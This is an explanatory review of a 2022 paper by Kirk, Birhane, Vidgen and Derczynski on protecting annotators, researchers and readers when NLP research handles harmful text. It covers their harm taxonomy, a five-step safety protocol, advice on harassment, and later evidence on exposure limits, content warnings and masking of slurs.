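# Bertie Vidgen and co-authors on handling and presenting harmful text in NLP research

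## What problem did the paper address, and how does it classify harmful text?

Natural language processing (NLP) is the field that builds and studies computer systems that work with human language. Its researchers need large collections of text, and much of that text comes from the open internet, with threats, false claims and demeaning stereotypes mixed in. Some researchers collect such material on purpose to build software that detects it. Others come across it while working on grammar or search. In both cases, somebody has to read it, and examples may end up in print. *Handling and Presenting Harmful Text in NLP Research* (Kirk, Birhane and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to classify the resulting risks, along with advice for research teams and a checklist called HarmCheck. It defines harmful text as text that creates a risk of harm to individuals, groups or society.

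### The authors and the two versions

Four people wrote the paper. Hannah Rose Kirk was at the University of Oxford and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, where Bertie Vidgen also worked. Abeba Birhane, at the Mozilla Foundation and University College Dublin, had co-written audits of large image datasets. Leon Derczynski, at the IT University of Copenhagen, had worked on online rumours and misogyny. Two of them had direct experience of the subject, as earlier papers by Kirk on gender bias and by Derczynski on misogyny had each set off a wave of online abuse.

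Vidgen came to the topic through hate speech. His doctorate at the Oxford Internet Institute dealt with Islamophobic hate speech among followers of UK political parties on Twitter, according to the institute's profile, *Bertram Vidgen*. In 2019 he was lead author of a paper on the open problems in detecting abusive content, which the four authors later cited on the danger of abuse to its victims and to people who handle it as data. In 2020 he and Derczynski published a systematic review, subtitled "Garbage in, garbage out", of the datasets used to train abuse detectors. He also co-wrote HateCheck (2021), a suite of tests of what a hate speech detector can and cannot recognise. He now works on AI benchmarks at the company Mercor and is a co-author of *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026).

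Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues posted the preprint of *Handling and Presenting Harmful Text* on 29 April 2022, with Derczynski as first author. The final version appeared that December in the Findings of EMNLP, a companion volume to one of the field's main conferences, with Kirk as first author and Derczynski as last. The central terms also changed between versions. Text that a study sets out to collect because it is harmful went from "elicited" to "sought", and harmful text that researchers meet while working on something else went from "spurious" to "unsought". The new terms are better, because "spurious harm" sounds like harm that isn't real, the opposite of what the authors meant.

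### The gap

Research on the harms of language technology had focused on systems already in use. Kirk and colleagues saw far less work on the earlier stages, when researchers design a study, process a dataset and publish the results. They argue that hazardous language needs safety protocols, like those in chemistry that protect people who handle poisonous gases or radioactive substances.

Vidgen and co-authors are concerned that research on harmful text can itself cause harm. Careless quotation repeats a demeaning picture of the people it concerns. Those who read abuse for a study suffer an emotional toll. A researcher who quotes a hateful post without comment may appear to agree with it. In the preprint, Derczynski and colleagues added that scholars from less well-represented groups might leave the field or never enter it. But they reject the idea of stopping such research, because harmful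 text is in many datasets and in the world, and nobody can tackle it without describing it.

Kirk and her co-authors also expected exposure to harmful text to grow. Language model developers had turned to web scrapes too large to check by hand, and critics responded by asking for better data and more audits. Kirk's team welcomes this but points out that it means more people reading the data.

The paper's claim of a gap is somewhat too broad. Audits of scraped datasets also take place before deployment, and the authors say that a substantial literature of such audits exists. Those audits report what the datasets contain, but they do not offer guidance on how auditors should cope with reading harmful text or how they should print what they find. The paper tries to fill this narrower gap, but the authors give no count of papers to show how wide it was.

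### What counts as harmful text

The framework sorts harms along three axes: the type of harm, whether the researcher sought the text, and whom it affects.

On the first axis, Kirk and colleagues call harmful text an "open class" that cannot be fully listed because new kinds keep appearing. They cover hate speech, abuse, slurs, threats, descriptions of harmful acts, propaganda, misinformation and negative stereotypes. They say child abuse and terrorism material probably needs safeguards beyond theirs.

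Within each type, effects can be brief or last for years, and they can be internal, such as fear or depression, or external, such as exclusion from a job or a service. Harm to individuals can also add up to harm to society. A false message about where to vote sends one person to the wrong building, and enough such messages disrupt an election. Problems in society can also affect individuals, as when a common unjust stereotype gets into data and then affects who gets access to resources.

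The authors define harmful text as a harm in itself, because of its intrinsic features, and as a cause of harm through its likely effects. But they also say that whether a text inflicts harm depends on its context, history, source, target and reader, so not every risky text does harm in every case. Taken literally, these statements conflict, because a text that is harmful by its very nature should do harm in every case.

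Read charitably, "inflict" may refer only to effects such as distress, while the harm in the text itself is an attack on somebody's standing, which is there whether or not anyone is upset. The authors cite the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, whose 2012 book *The Harm in Hate Speech* argues roughly that public hate undermines the assurance that members of a group count as equals. This reading works for hate speech but much less well for misinformation. The false message about voting does its damage by misdirecting people, and it is hard to say what harm would remain if nobody ever read it. "Intrinsic" is also an awkward word for slurs that some communities have reclaimed, since the same word can be abusive from one speaker and friendly from another.

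In the preprint, Derczynski and colleagues avoided the problem by defining harmful content simply as content that damages the well-being or safety of a person, group or society. That definition is cleaner but less useful to a research team, which has to decide on precautions before anyone has been harmed. The practical advice needs the idea of risk, which the final version adds. The claim about intrinsic harm would matter mainly for quotation. If a slur is a harm in itself, printing it does some harm even to a willing reader who has seen a warning, so a warning alone can't be enough.

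### Sought and unsought text

The second axis is whether researchers were looking for the harmful text. A team that compiles a hate speech dataset searches for hate and will find a lot of it, but a team that trains a general language model on web pages will also find some without looking for it.

When a project seeks out harmful text, nearly everyone on it will encounter abuse, and some will read it all day. But they know to expect it, so the team can brief people, limit what they read and arrange support. Unsought harmful text is less common, but people are unprepared for it. Kirk and colleagues do not measure either effect, and they acknowledge that unsought text can be just as harmful.

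The preprint and the final version give different reasons why the advice mainly addresses sought text. In the preprint, Derczynski and colleagues said that this was where the risk was "greatest and most direct". In the final version, they say that other researchers had already documented unsought harm much more thoroughly. They don't explain the change, but they may have dropped the first reason because it is hard to reconcile with their admission that unsought text may be equally harmful. The second reason has a weakness too, since a paper that documents slurs in a web scrape is of little help to an engineer who opens one of the files without warning. For such cases, the authors mostly make whoever builds the dataset responsible for auditing and safeguarding it before release. They also caution that a crude filter that deletes every sentence containing "gay" or "sex" would delete the ways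 whole communities talk about sexual health.

### Who is at risk

The third axis divides people into three groups, which can overlap.

Data subjects are the people and groups whom a dataset represents, including the targets of abuse. Kirk and colleagues describe two opposite ways of wronging them. A dataset can make a group too visible by including a large amount of text that portrays it negatively, or erase the group by leaving out its experience, so that systems built on the data don't account for it. Both can happen at once, when a group appears rarely and mostly in hostile text. In the preprint, the authors stressed that the harm begins when the insult is posted online, before any research, and that a dataset then preserves the insult and spreads it wherever the dataset is shared.

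Publishing harmful text can add to the harm. The authors cite a 2018 study by Pennycook, Cannon and Rand, which found that people rate a false headline as more accurate if they have seen it before. A paper on misinformation that quotes false claims without correcting them could therefore spread them a little further. The authors also warn that researchers who do not belong to the group under attack can come to see the abuse only as data.

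The next group is people who work with the data. Their main risk is vicarious trauma, psychological harm from repeated exposure to material about harm done to others. Annotators, who read and label the items in a dataset, have the most contact, but the authors describe exposure throughout the project. The person who runs keyword searches for racist posts, the programmer who prints the first few rows of a file to check that it loaded, and the analyst who reads a model's mistakes one by one all encounter harmful text. Those who write up the results see the worst examples again, and they risk their reputations if a screenshot circulates without its context.

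Derczynski and colleagues discuss readers and reviewers last, using the example of a reviewer's complaint about a hate speech paper that quoted a violent sentence about Muslims. The reviewer found the quotation uncomfortable despite a warning and wanted such quotations removed. Derczynski and colleagues called the comment "paraphrased" in the preprint, which suggests it came from a real review, but "synthetic" in the final version. It illustrates what an objection might look like, but isn't evidence of how often reviewers object.

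One person can belong to more than one group. In the preprint's example, a woman who studies a dataset of online misogyny may find it harder to read than a male colleague would, especially if she has been a target herself. The scheme leaves out bystanders, who are not in the data, do not work on it and never chose to read about it. In an appendix, Kirk and co-authors apply their checklist to a 2021 audit by Birhane and others of a dataset of images and captions, and they list family members and colleagues who might glimpse the screen among the people at risk.

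### Three projects on the axes

The axes are easier to judge when applied to specific projects, such as a hate speech classifier, a part-of-speech tagger (software that marks each word as a noun, verb and so on) trained on web text, or an audit of a scraped dataset.

| Project | Type of harm | Sought? | Who is most at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech classifier | Hate speech, slurs, threats; known in advance | Yes | Annotators; the targeted groups; readers of quoted posts |
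| Part-of-speech tagger | Whatever the web pages contain; unknown in advance | No | Annotators and engineers without a briefing; groups that the corpus stereotypes or omits |
| Dataset audit | Several types; partly known | Yes, for the auditor | The auditor; people in the data; readers of the findings |

Kirk and colleagues count the toxic material in a dataset audit as sought, because auditors go looking for it. The people who scraped the dataset probably never wanted that material, so for them it was unsought. If the tagger were trained on the same files that were audited, one hateful sentence would fall into both categories, depending on who opened the file and why. This axis therefore describes a project's relation to a text, which can't be determined from the text alone. That is fine for planning, since preparation depends on what people expect, but nobody can label a dataset "unsought"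 once for every user.

The framework is least useful for projects like the tagger. The tagger's annotators may come across the same harmful sentence as the auditor, with less warning, but HarmCheck is not meant for their project.

### Who decides what is harmful

People judge harm differently, and Kirk and colleagues cite two studies that found differences between groups. Costello and colleagues (2019) found that men and political conservatives were less disturbed by hateful material than women and liberals were. Sap and colleagues (2022) found that annotators who scored high on measures of racist and conservative beliefs rated anti-Black language as less toxic. A post's label in a dataset therefore depends partly on who labelled it.

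The authors go further and argue that the experience of people who face abuse must direct how researchers understand harm. They draw on scholars such as Ruha Benjamin, and on Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein, who use "privilege hazard" for the difficulty that people in comfortable positions have in recognising injustice. For example, the authors say that white researchers should not be the ones to decide whether a given use of a variant of a racial slur against Black people is offensive.

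The two studies don't establish this by themselves, because they show that groups disagree but not who is right. The case therefore rests on the argument from lived experience, which is persuasive for slurs and stereotypes because the people targeted know things that others miss. The argument is weaker for misinformation. Medical evidence determines whether a vaccine causes a disease, whoever the false claim is aimed at. Members of a targeted group also disagree among themselves, and Vidgen and his co-authors offer no procedure for handling this beyond calling the assessment of harm reflective and ongoing. Elsewhere they say that text harmful to any group is harmful text, which settles disputes in favour of caution but makes the category very wide.

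### The limits the authors admit

Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that they based their recommendations on a few workflows they knew of and assumed were typical, without surveying how people work with text data. They accept that many of the recommendations may be no use in some settings. They also leave aside the harm that models do after training on harmful text.

The paper's four authors write that they are well-resourced researchers at Western universities and institutes, and that they expect to have blind spots. They say they cannot claim to have centred the views of annotators, many of whom are underpaid. By their own standard this is a serious gap, since annotators are among the people who best know how the work affects those who do it. In response, they count annotators as members of the research team and ask other researchers to do the same.

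## How should a research team protect the people who work with harmful text?

Kirk and colleagues propose a five-step safety protocol modelled on a chemistry laboratory: brief, check in, limit, support and de-brief. Chemists can often look up how much of a substance is dangerous, but nobody has worked out how much hate speech a person can safely read, and the protocol includes no figure for it.

### The five steps

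Before anyone opens the data, a briefing should tell everyone on the project its purpose and what they are likely to read. This mostly helps newcomers and requires little beyond preparation time. Kirk and colleagues advise against working alone. They also advise against starting without somebody who has done similar work, unless the team first studies earlier projects closely. Working as a team reduces what each person reads but not the total, and it exposes more people, so it helps less than it seems to.

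Vidgen and co-authors want frequent check-ins throughout the project, with direct communication between annotators and researchers and both anonymous and individual ways to give feedback. At a minimum, people should have somewhere to talk about the work, even just to vent. This matters most for junior staff, who may not want to admit distress to the person who renews their contract. Check-ins take up senior researchers' time, and feedback is hard to keep anonymous in a team of three. The authors also expect regular contact to improve the research.

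Limiting exposure is the most technical step. In active learning, a model selects the examples most useful for its training, often those it classifies with the least confidence, so people have fewer to label. Transfer learning also reduces labelling by starting with a model already trained on a related task. Programmers can build and debug their code on harmless dummy data and switch to the real text only to train a model. Of all the suggestions, this one probably offers the most protection for the effort, since basic checks on code don't require real abuse. For annotators, the authors suggest masking harmful words, but they concede that this may interfere with the labelling.

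Support means mental health services for anyone who works with the text, including people who would hesitate to ask because of stigma. The authors admit that paid counselling may be "infeasibly expensive for the average research lab". A lab that can't afford it can refer people to campus or company services, or at least to free material, such as the 500 resources that the Vicarious Trauma Toolkit lists, though a list of links helps a distressed annotator much less than a counsellor would.

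The project ends with a de-brief. Coordinators explain what effect they expect the research to have, and everyone discusses what went wrong or surprised them, with as little hierarchy as possible. This may help people see the point of what they read, but much of the benefit goes to the next project. People also need to be paid to attend, since their other work is finished.

Only the third step directly reduces how much harmful text people read. The others prepare people for it or help them afterwards, so a lab that holds good meetings but sets no limits still exposes its staff to just as much harmful text.

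### How much is too much?

In an earlier paper, *Challenges and Frontiers in Abusive Content Detection*, Vidgen (2019) and five co-authors discussed the lack of support for researchers who work with abusive content, and offered guidelines. Bonaldi, Chung and colleagues (2024) summarise the precautions in *NLP for Counterspeech against Hate*, a survey of research on replies that oppose hate. Researchers should explain the social purpose of the work, cap annotation at three hours a day, ensure regular breaks, and hold several meetings where people can raise problems. The 2022 steps also include explaining the purpose and holding meetings, but not the three-hour cap.

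Bonaldi and colleagues write that simple precautions like these are "enough to safeguard the annotators' mental health". They give no evidence for this claim, which is much stronger than anyone can currently support.

Later projects set their own limits. For *HarmPot* (2024), a scheme for labelling how likely a social media post is to lead to offline violence, researchers in India let annotators read at most 200 texts a week. They also arranged counselling and held a compulsory weekly "venting out" meeting. Three people labelled each of about 2,000 texts. If the same three had labelled them all, the cap would have made the job take at least ten weeks.

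*STEMTOX* (Swain, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025), a study of toxic memes, limited each annotator to 50 items a day and ran a daily 15-minute wellbeing session with online activities that the World Health Organization suggests. Twelve people shared 6,300 memes, with three labels for each meme, so each person had about 1,575 memes to label in the first round alone. That takes 32 working days at 50 a day.

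Neither team reports testing whether its limits worked. The numbers also measure different things. Someone who reads one post a minute will read 180 in three hours, nearly the whole weekly allowance in *HarmPot*. In *STEMTOX*, annotators judged 77% of the memes toxic in the first round, and the second round used only those memes. The daily limit stayed at 50, but the amount of toxic material within it went up. A cap on items is therefore a poor guide to exposure unless the team also decides how much of each batch can be harmful.

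### What annotators have reported

Two DeepMind projects that predate the final version of the 2022 paper limited the share or amount of harmful text that annotators saw, and asked them how they felt. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl and colleagues (2021) had contractors judge whether text from language models was toxic. Google's internal labelling platform hired the contractors and paid them for their time, not per item. They could opt out, choose how long to spend on the task, or alternate it with harmless work. At most 30% of the samples scored above 0.5 on an automatic toxicity scale from 0 to 1.

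The researchers asked annotators whether the task had a worse effect on their wellbeing than similar tasks without negative language. They asked after the first 100 annotations and then roughly every two and three-quarter hours, so most people answered several times. Counting each person's most negative answer, 62.3% reported a worse effect (30.2% chose "much more" and 32.1% "a bit more"), 26.4% reported no difference, and 11.3% reported a smaller effect. These percentages would fit a group of just 53 people. Using the worst answer is sensible for a team that wants early warning, but it counts one bad afternoon the same as weeks of distress.

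The other project was *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), which introduced a chatbot called Sparrow. In one task, crowdworkers tried to talk the chatbot into breaking a rule, such as a ban on insults. In 12 of 533 surveys (2.3%), they reported a worse effect on their wellbeing than from similar work without harmful language. In the other task, crowdworkers read a conversation and judged whether the chatbot had broken a rule, and they reported a worse effect in 13 of 209 surveys (6.2%).

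The Sparrow researchers found the gap between their results and Welbl's surprising, but said the studies weren't directly comparable because the set-ups and annotators differed. The 2.3% is also a share of completed surveys, while the 62.3% is a share of people, each counted by their worst experience. Sparrow's annotators could also answer that they had seen no harmful language. In the pilots, 106 of 120 people gave that answer, so the low figures may partly reflect how little abuse came up.

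The researchers guessed that mixing harmful and harmless rules and letting people skip tasks had helped, but they had not tested this. Their guess looks doubtful because Welbl's annotators also had mixed material and could opt out. Both surveys may also have missed people who found the work so unpleasant that they left before answering.

To protect annotators, the Sparrow researchers set strict limits for each type of harm and raised them only if annotators reported no effect on their wellbeing. As a result, they collected less data on some rules. Training did not reduce violations of several of these rules, including those against stereotypes and insults, and the researchers suggest the shortage of data as one possible reason. Protecting annotators may therefore have left the chatbot more likely to insult its users, a trade-off that the five steps do not address.

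These results are several years old and rest on crude self-reports. *I've Seen Enough* (2025) uses a stronger design to study content moderators, who review posts for online platforms. In one part, 166 moderators at an international contractor completed measures of their mental health. In the other, the researchers compared moderators with technology support workers, using diagnostic interviews as well as questionnaires. The comparison group lets them separate the effects of the material from those of an ordinary screen job, which neither DeepMind survey could do. But moderators who watch graphic video may react differently from annotators who read posts.

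### Tests of protective measures

Very few studies have tested a protective measure against a control group. *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) did so for hateful text. Eighty people acted as moderators for a fictional news site and worked with a set of 100 comments. The first group saw the comments unchanged. The second saw them with a grey cover over mentions of the people under attack. The third saw them after a language model had reworded the offensive expressions. The fourth got both changes and could click to see the original words.

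The changes did not reduce fatigue or negative emotion. Accuracy stayed between 0.75 and 0.80 in all groups, and the people who saw reworded comments identified slightly more of the hateful ones. In interviews, participants nevertheless described the software as a buffer that gave them time to prepare. The study does not show that masking makes annotators feel better, though with about 20 people per group and a short simulated job, it could have missed a modest benefit or one that builds up over months.

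Participants who saw altered comments rated them as less severe. That may not matter when a moderator only has to decide whether to remove a post, but it would distort a dataset whose labels record how hateful each post is. Kirk and co-authors were right to worry that masking could constrain annotation.

Results for images are more encouraging. Park and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which blurring or greyscaling pictures improved moderators' emotional responses without reducing their accuracy. Breaks have had mixed results. Pleasant videos reduced negative emotions among people labelling footage of car accidents, but cute and relaxing images had no effect on people moderating racist, sexist and threatening text. Blurring softens a picture's immediate impact, whereas the harm in a hateful sentence comes from its meaning, which annotators have to understand to label it. If that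 is why the results differ, having annotators read less harmful text is more likely to help than showing it to them in a softened form.

Red-teamers often have to write harmful text themselves, because they try to make an AI system produce harmful output so that its developers can fix it. One of Sparrow's annotators felt bad about what they had typed and wanted the researchers to know they didn't believe it. The researchers then changed the instructions to say that they understood this. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), researchers sent people who reviewed red-teaming conversations an optional survey after ten tasks, asking how often they had felt various positive and negative emotions.

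*When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) borrows ideas from other professions that involve similar interactions. It recommends presenting red-teaming as part of a mission to protect users, making employment less precarious, and "de-roling", a routine for stepping out of the role after a session. De-roling seems a good fit for the discomfort that Sparrow's annotators described, and the five steps of 2022 include nothing like it. But the proposal rests on analogy, and the paper calls for empirical research.

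### Can language models do the reading instead?

The 2025 papers on moderation are sceptical that language models could spare annotators most of the harmful text by labelling it for them. *Wellbeing-Centered UX* (2025) calls human involvement indispensable because the judgements are subtle, mistakes are costly and policies keep changing. Park and colleagues cite a 2024 report by the platform X, which stated that 99.75% of more than two million removed hate speech posts had needed a human moderator. They also found language models too inaccurate and inconsistent in the studies they reviewed. Models have improved a lot since then, so those studies are a poor guide to what a current one can do. X's figure also describes one company's procedures rather than what the technology allows.

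Even with a more accurate model, people would still have to decide what counts as hateful in a new language or community, and label a sample to check the model against. How much harmful text they read depends on which posts the model sends them. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 posts are hateful, and a model flags 1,200 for annotators to read, of which 900 are hateful. The annotators read 88% fewer posts but only 10% fewer hateful ones, and the hateful share of what they read rises from a tenth to three-quarters. They would read far less hate if the model classified the obvious cases itself and sent them only a few hundred doubtful ones. A lab that wants to protect its annotators should therefore count the harmful posts they still read, as well as the hours of labelling saved.

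### Crowdworkers

The five steps fit a small team whose members know each other. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that it is harder to stay in contact with crowdworkers, whom a research team usually hires through an outside platform. Most of the other steps are also harder to carry out with crowdworkers. A crowdworker generally can't use a university's counselling service and may have moved on to another job before the de-brief. Kirk and colleagues recommend counting annotators as members of the team, but this doesn't by itself give them the support that other members have.

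The *HarmPot* researchers chose not to use crowdworkers or outside annotators, so that they could guarantee the counselling and the meetings. Not every lab can do this, but the Sparrow study shows that some protection is possible on a crowdsourcing platform. Its annotators had exposure budgets, surveys and the right to skip a task. Skipping protected them only partly, because in the rating task they read the conversation before deciding whether to continue, so they could see the harmful text even if they declined.

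The five steps leave out pay, which affects whether the limits work. Annotators paid per item lose income whenever they take a break or skip an upsetting post, and a weekly cap cuts their earnings. Welbl and colleagues avoided part of this problem by using a platform that paid for time. A lab that hires crowdworkers would need to do something similar to keep these protections from reducing annotators' income.

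### Harassment after publication

Publishing on hate or prejudice can also put researchers in danger. Some have received death threats and fake pornographic images of themselves, and some have faced doxxing, the publication of their private details. Kirk and colleagues describe abuse that two of them faced. Kirk's 2021 paper on gender bias, published at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, drew misogynistic attacks on Twitter.

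A study of misogyny in Danish, which Derczynski co-wrote for the ACL conference the same year, drew a more severe response. People abused and doxxed the researchers by name. Some filed freedom of information requests expressly to waste the researchers' time, and others complained to their funders. Politicians publicly attacked the researchers and their institution, and the national press ran hostile opinion pieces.

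Vidgen and co-authors advise researchers to tell their employer, including its press and legal departments, before publication that harassment may follow. Employers should have a procedure ready. Researchers should also consider hiding or removing personal details that an attacker could use, such as a private phone number. They don't have to answer every journalist, and can look at an outlet's past coverage before deciding. The authors add that some heated criticism is legitimate, and that they don't mean to discourage debate.

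This advice is sensible and mostly easy to follow, but it rests on two cases and on guidance from outside the field, and the paper doesn't test whether it works. Removing a phone number may prevent a threatening call, but it won't stop a politician's speech or a stack of information requests. For those, researchers need an institution that will answer on their behalf. In the Danish case, critics complained directly to the funders, so it would make sense to warn funders in advance as well as the employer.

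## How should a paper show harmful examples, and do warnings and masking work?

Kirk and colleagues think it is safest to print no harmful examples, but they accept that some papers can't explain their method or problem without one. For those papers, they suggest four techniques inspired by fact-checking guides for journalists: preview, distance, disclaim and respect.

### The four techniques

Preview lets readers decide whether to see harmful text. Authors should keep such text off the first page and place a content warning that stands out visually at least a page before the first example. Sections, tables and figures that contain harmful text can have their own warnings.

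Authors should distance their own views from the text they quote, so that even someone who glances at a single page can tell the two apart. They should quote as little as possible and format every example the same way. They can set quotations in grey type or print a watermark across them. In the preprint, Derczynski and colleagues pointed out that a watermark also makes it harder to take a misleading screenshot. Authors can go further and use placeholders, as in "I hate [IDENTITY]", which keeps the grammar and hostility of a sentence without repeating an attack on a particular group.

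The "disclaim" technique is mainly for misinformation. Authors should label a false claim as false and print the true one beside it, with a reference. If they quote someone who blames the MMR vaccine for autism, they should add that the two aren't linked. They should also give the text's source, though privacy may require something as vague as "From a Twitter user, November 2020". The preprint treated corrections as a fifth technique, "replace", and also applied it to abuse, where authors would restate what kind of abuse an example contains. The final version moves corrections into "disclaim" and mostly confines them to false claims, which makes sense because a slur alone contains no factual claim to correct.

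Respect concerns the people in the data. Authors should remove usernames and other identifying details, blur identifying images, and avoid adopting the data's insulting names for groups. They should also try to consider how the example would look to the people it describes. Identifying details are easy to miss. Kirk and colleagues illustrate watermarking with an abusive chat log from an online game in which several players' screen names are still legible.

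### From a raw post to a printed example

Suppose a team studies hostility towards migrants on a local web forum. In one post, a user calls the migrants a slur twice, blames them for a measles outbreak and demands that the town send them away. The team's draft opens with the whole post in ordinary type, including the username.

The team should first ask whether it needs the quotation. If the paper introduces a faster classifier, a description like the one above is enough. If the paper explains how annotators should label posts that mix slurs with false health claims, readers probably need to see one. In that case, the team moves the post to page four and adds a warning to the abstract that the paper quotes racist abuse and medical misinformation. It then removes the username, cuts the sentence that repeats the insult, and replaces the slur. The printed version, in grey type, looks like this:

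> **Hateful and false example** (forum user, March 2022): "The [SLUR] brought measles here. Send them back."
>
> **Correction:** Health officials traced the outbreak to a resident who had returned from a holiday.

A reference to the officials' findings would follow. Readers of this version can't tell which slur the post contained, which matters if it was a coded word that classifiers tend to miss. They may also still be able to identify the person who wrote it by pasting the remaining words into a search engine. A paraphrase would protect that person better, but readers would no longer see the actual data. The four techniques don't determine whether protecting the person or showing the data matters more.

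### The reviewer's objection

The invented reviewer who complained about a quoted threat against Muslims called such quotations "distracting and useless" in a paper about methods, so he or she would probably object even to the masked version. Kirk and colleagues answer that authors have to balance readers' welfare against the need to show the nature and severity of the problem. They therefore want authors to justify every harmful example clearly and present it carefully.

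Nozza and Hovy (2023), in *The State of Profanity Obfuscation in Natural Language Processing Scientific Publications*, favour quotation more strongly. They argue that euphemisms can't convey hostility and that scholars have a responsibility to report accurately how severe hate speech is. But they also think it would be wrong to exclude people who don't want to read slurs from hate speech research, especially those the slurs target.

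The severity of threats is a reason to quote one, but one is enough to show readers what kind of text a study deals with. Quoting more doesn't show how common threats are, which requires a count. A paper about a dataset has a better case for several examples, since readers need to see what annotators labelled to judge the labels. The reviewer's complaint is therefore reasonable for only some papers.

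The comment also shows a weakness in the preview technique. A warning gives reviewers very little choice because, unlike ordinary readers, who can close the paper, they have agreed to read all of it. A conference could ask reviewers beforehand whether they are willing to take papers that quote abuse.

### Do content warnings reduce distress?

The preprint says trigger warnings "can risk reinforcing harm". The final version keeps this caution but adds that the benefits of signposting "likely outweigh the risks", without citing evidence of the benefits.

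As evidence of the risk, both versions cite a 2021 experiment by the psychologists Victoria Bridgland and Melanie Takarangi. Manis (2022), in *Trigger warnings might prolong the aversive aspects of negative memories*, describes how 209 people recalled a bad event from the previous two weeks. The researchers told one group beforehand that this would be distressing. The warning made people feel worse while they waited, but it did not make the recall itself more distressing. At a second session two weeks later, however, the warned group reported that the event still affected them more. Many of the effects were small, and the researchers could not control how serious the events were. Participants were also recalling their own experiences, which is very different from reading a quoted insult in a conference paper. The study is therefore weak evidence that a paper's content warning would do harm.

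Much more evidence is now available from *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings*, in which Bridgland, Jones and Bellet (2023) combined the results of earlier experiments. They included 12 studies with over 7,000 participants, according to their Heterodox Academy article, *The Illusion of 'Following the Science' in the War Over Trigger Warnings*. Of the 144 effects they analysed, 142 came from samples that included trauma survivors. Life in Mind, an Australian suicide-prevention site, gives the figures from the 2022 preprint in a summary with the same title as the meta-analysis. The effect size d is the difference between the averages of the warned and unwarned groups, in standard deviations.

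| Outcome | Effect size (d) | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reaction to the material | 0.02 | −0.05 to 0.10 |
| Negative feelings before the material | 0.43 | 0.09 to 0.77 |
| Avoidance of the material | 0.06 | −0.09 to 0.21 |
| Comprehension | 0.06 | −0.02 to 0.14 |

On average, people who had seen a warning were about as upset by the material as people who hadn't, and the first interval is narrow enough to make any sizeable benefit unlikely. The warnings did make people more anxious beforehand, but the second interval is wide, so the increase could be barely noticeable or quite large. Bridgland and her co-authors suggest that people may not know how to use the information in a warning. In one study, most participants who were asked what came to mind when they saw a warning mentioned no helpful way of coping.

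These experiments differ somewhat from reading an NLP paper. According to The Mental Elf's *Trigger warnings*, a commentary by three suicide-prevention researchers, the meta-analysis covered only warnings that material might stir up memories or emotions connected with past experiences, and left out general advisories such as film age ratings. A line such as "this paper contains offensive examples" is arguably closer to an age rating. Most of the studies also took place in a single session, so they can't show the effects on someone who reviews hate speech papers every year.

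The wording of a warning may also matter. Setionago (2026), in *How the wording of a trigger warning changes our psychological response*, reports an experiment in which 143 adults watched a 12-minute film with scenes of physical and sexual violence and a fatal car accident. One group read a detailed warning that described the violence and the reactions it might cause. Another read only that the film might be distressing, and a third saw just an age restriction. Neither warning reduced anxiety. Over the next three days, people who read the vague warning had more unwanted memories of the film than those who read the detailed one. Overall distress did not differ between the groups.

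*How to Design a Trigger Warning* (Willems, Glombiewski and colleagues, 2026), a conference summary of this study and a second one, concludes that warnings are "most beneficial" when they specify the content and the likely reactions. "Beneficial" may be too strong, because the advantage Setionago reports is over the vague warning, and the group with only an age restriction had no surge of unwanted memories either. The result still gives authors a reason to name the kind of harm instead of printing a generic notice. The 2022 preprint recommended a brief description of the harms, and that advice now looks better supported than it was then.

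### Do warnings give readers a choice?

A warning that doesn't reduce distress could still be worth printing if it lets people decide for themselves whether to read on, but the evidence suggests that few people use warnings to avoid material. In their published abstract, Bridgland and colleagues call the findings on avoidance mixed: warnings either made no difference or, in certain circumstances, made people more likely to engage with the material.

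Flinders University's *Curiosity killed the trigger warning* (2025) describes a study outside the laboratory in which 261 people aged 17 to 25 kept a diary for a week. Nearly 90% of those who saw a trigger warning chose to view the content anyway, and they mostly gave curiosity as the reason. People with more symptoms of post-traumatic stress, anxiety or depression were no more likely to avoid it. The diaries don't show how many people would have looked at the same posts without a warning, so they can't establish the "forbidden fruit" effect that Bridgland, who led the study, describes.

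Somebody who reads a warning and carries on has still made a decision, so high viewing rates don't show that the choice is worthless either. In *Students' Beliefs About Trigger Warnings*, Sevincer, Tenbrueggen and Sokolis (2024) analysed 198 survey responses from German students. They found that 83% wanted warnings before potentially upsetting material, although 60% expected a warning to give them negative feelings beforehand. This makes sense if students value knowing what is coming more than they mind brief unease, though the researchers call it perhaps paradoxical. Some students did overrate the practical effect of warnings, since 48% thought a warning would lead them to avoid the material.

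Being able to choose whether to view something can matter for reasons that a distress scale doesn't measure. The Mental Elf's contributors give the example of some Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Australians, who hold a strong cultural prohibition against seeing the name or image of a person who has died. A warning lets them observe that prohibition. Similarly, a Muslim researcher might prefer not to read threats against Muslims on a particular day, even if reading them would cause no lasting harm.

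Some authors may also hope that a warning shows consideration. Pratt, Jones and colleagues tested this in *Sending Signals* with 738 American undergraduates, who watched a short lecture on trauma. The instructor began by giving a trigger warning, calling the class a safe space, doing both or doing neither. The safe-space message made students more comfortable and trusting, but trigger warnings may not make them feel more supported, according to Flinders University's *Trigger warnings fall flat, but safe spaces build trust in the classroom* (2025).

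Kirk and her co-authors' judgement that the benefits outweigh the risks is therefore plausible if they mean that warnings give readers a choice, but the evidence is against them if they mean that warnings protect readers from distress. To have that choice, readers also need to be able to skip the examples and still follow the argument. Authors can make this possible by putting the examples in one marked section or an appendix. A warning on page one helps much less if slurs appear throughout the paper.

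### Does masking work?

Obfuscation hides part of an offensive word, usually by replacing a letter with an asterisk, while keeping the word recognizable. The preprint instructed authors to mask the vowels in slurs. The final version drops this instruction from its main guidelines, though an appendix describes a paper that masked the first vowel.

Nozza and Hovy surveyed how authors masked profanities in 150 papers from 2021 proceedings. The papers came from three of the field's main conferences (67 from ACL, 15 from EACL and 11 from EMNLP) and from the Workshop on Online Abuse and Harms (57). They found no shared method. Some authors hid the first vowel, and others hid two letters, the first letter, or everything except the first letter. One paper masked the same vulgar word in two ways, and a reader could take one of them for "putty". In a paper that Kirk co-wrote, the asterisk stood next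 to a vowel instead of replacing it, so the word appeared to have an extra letter.

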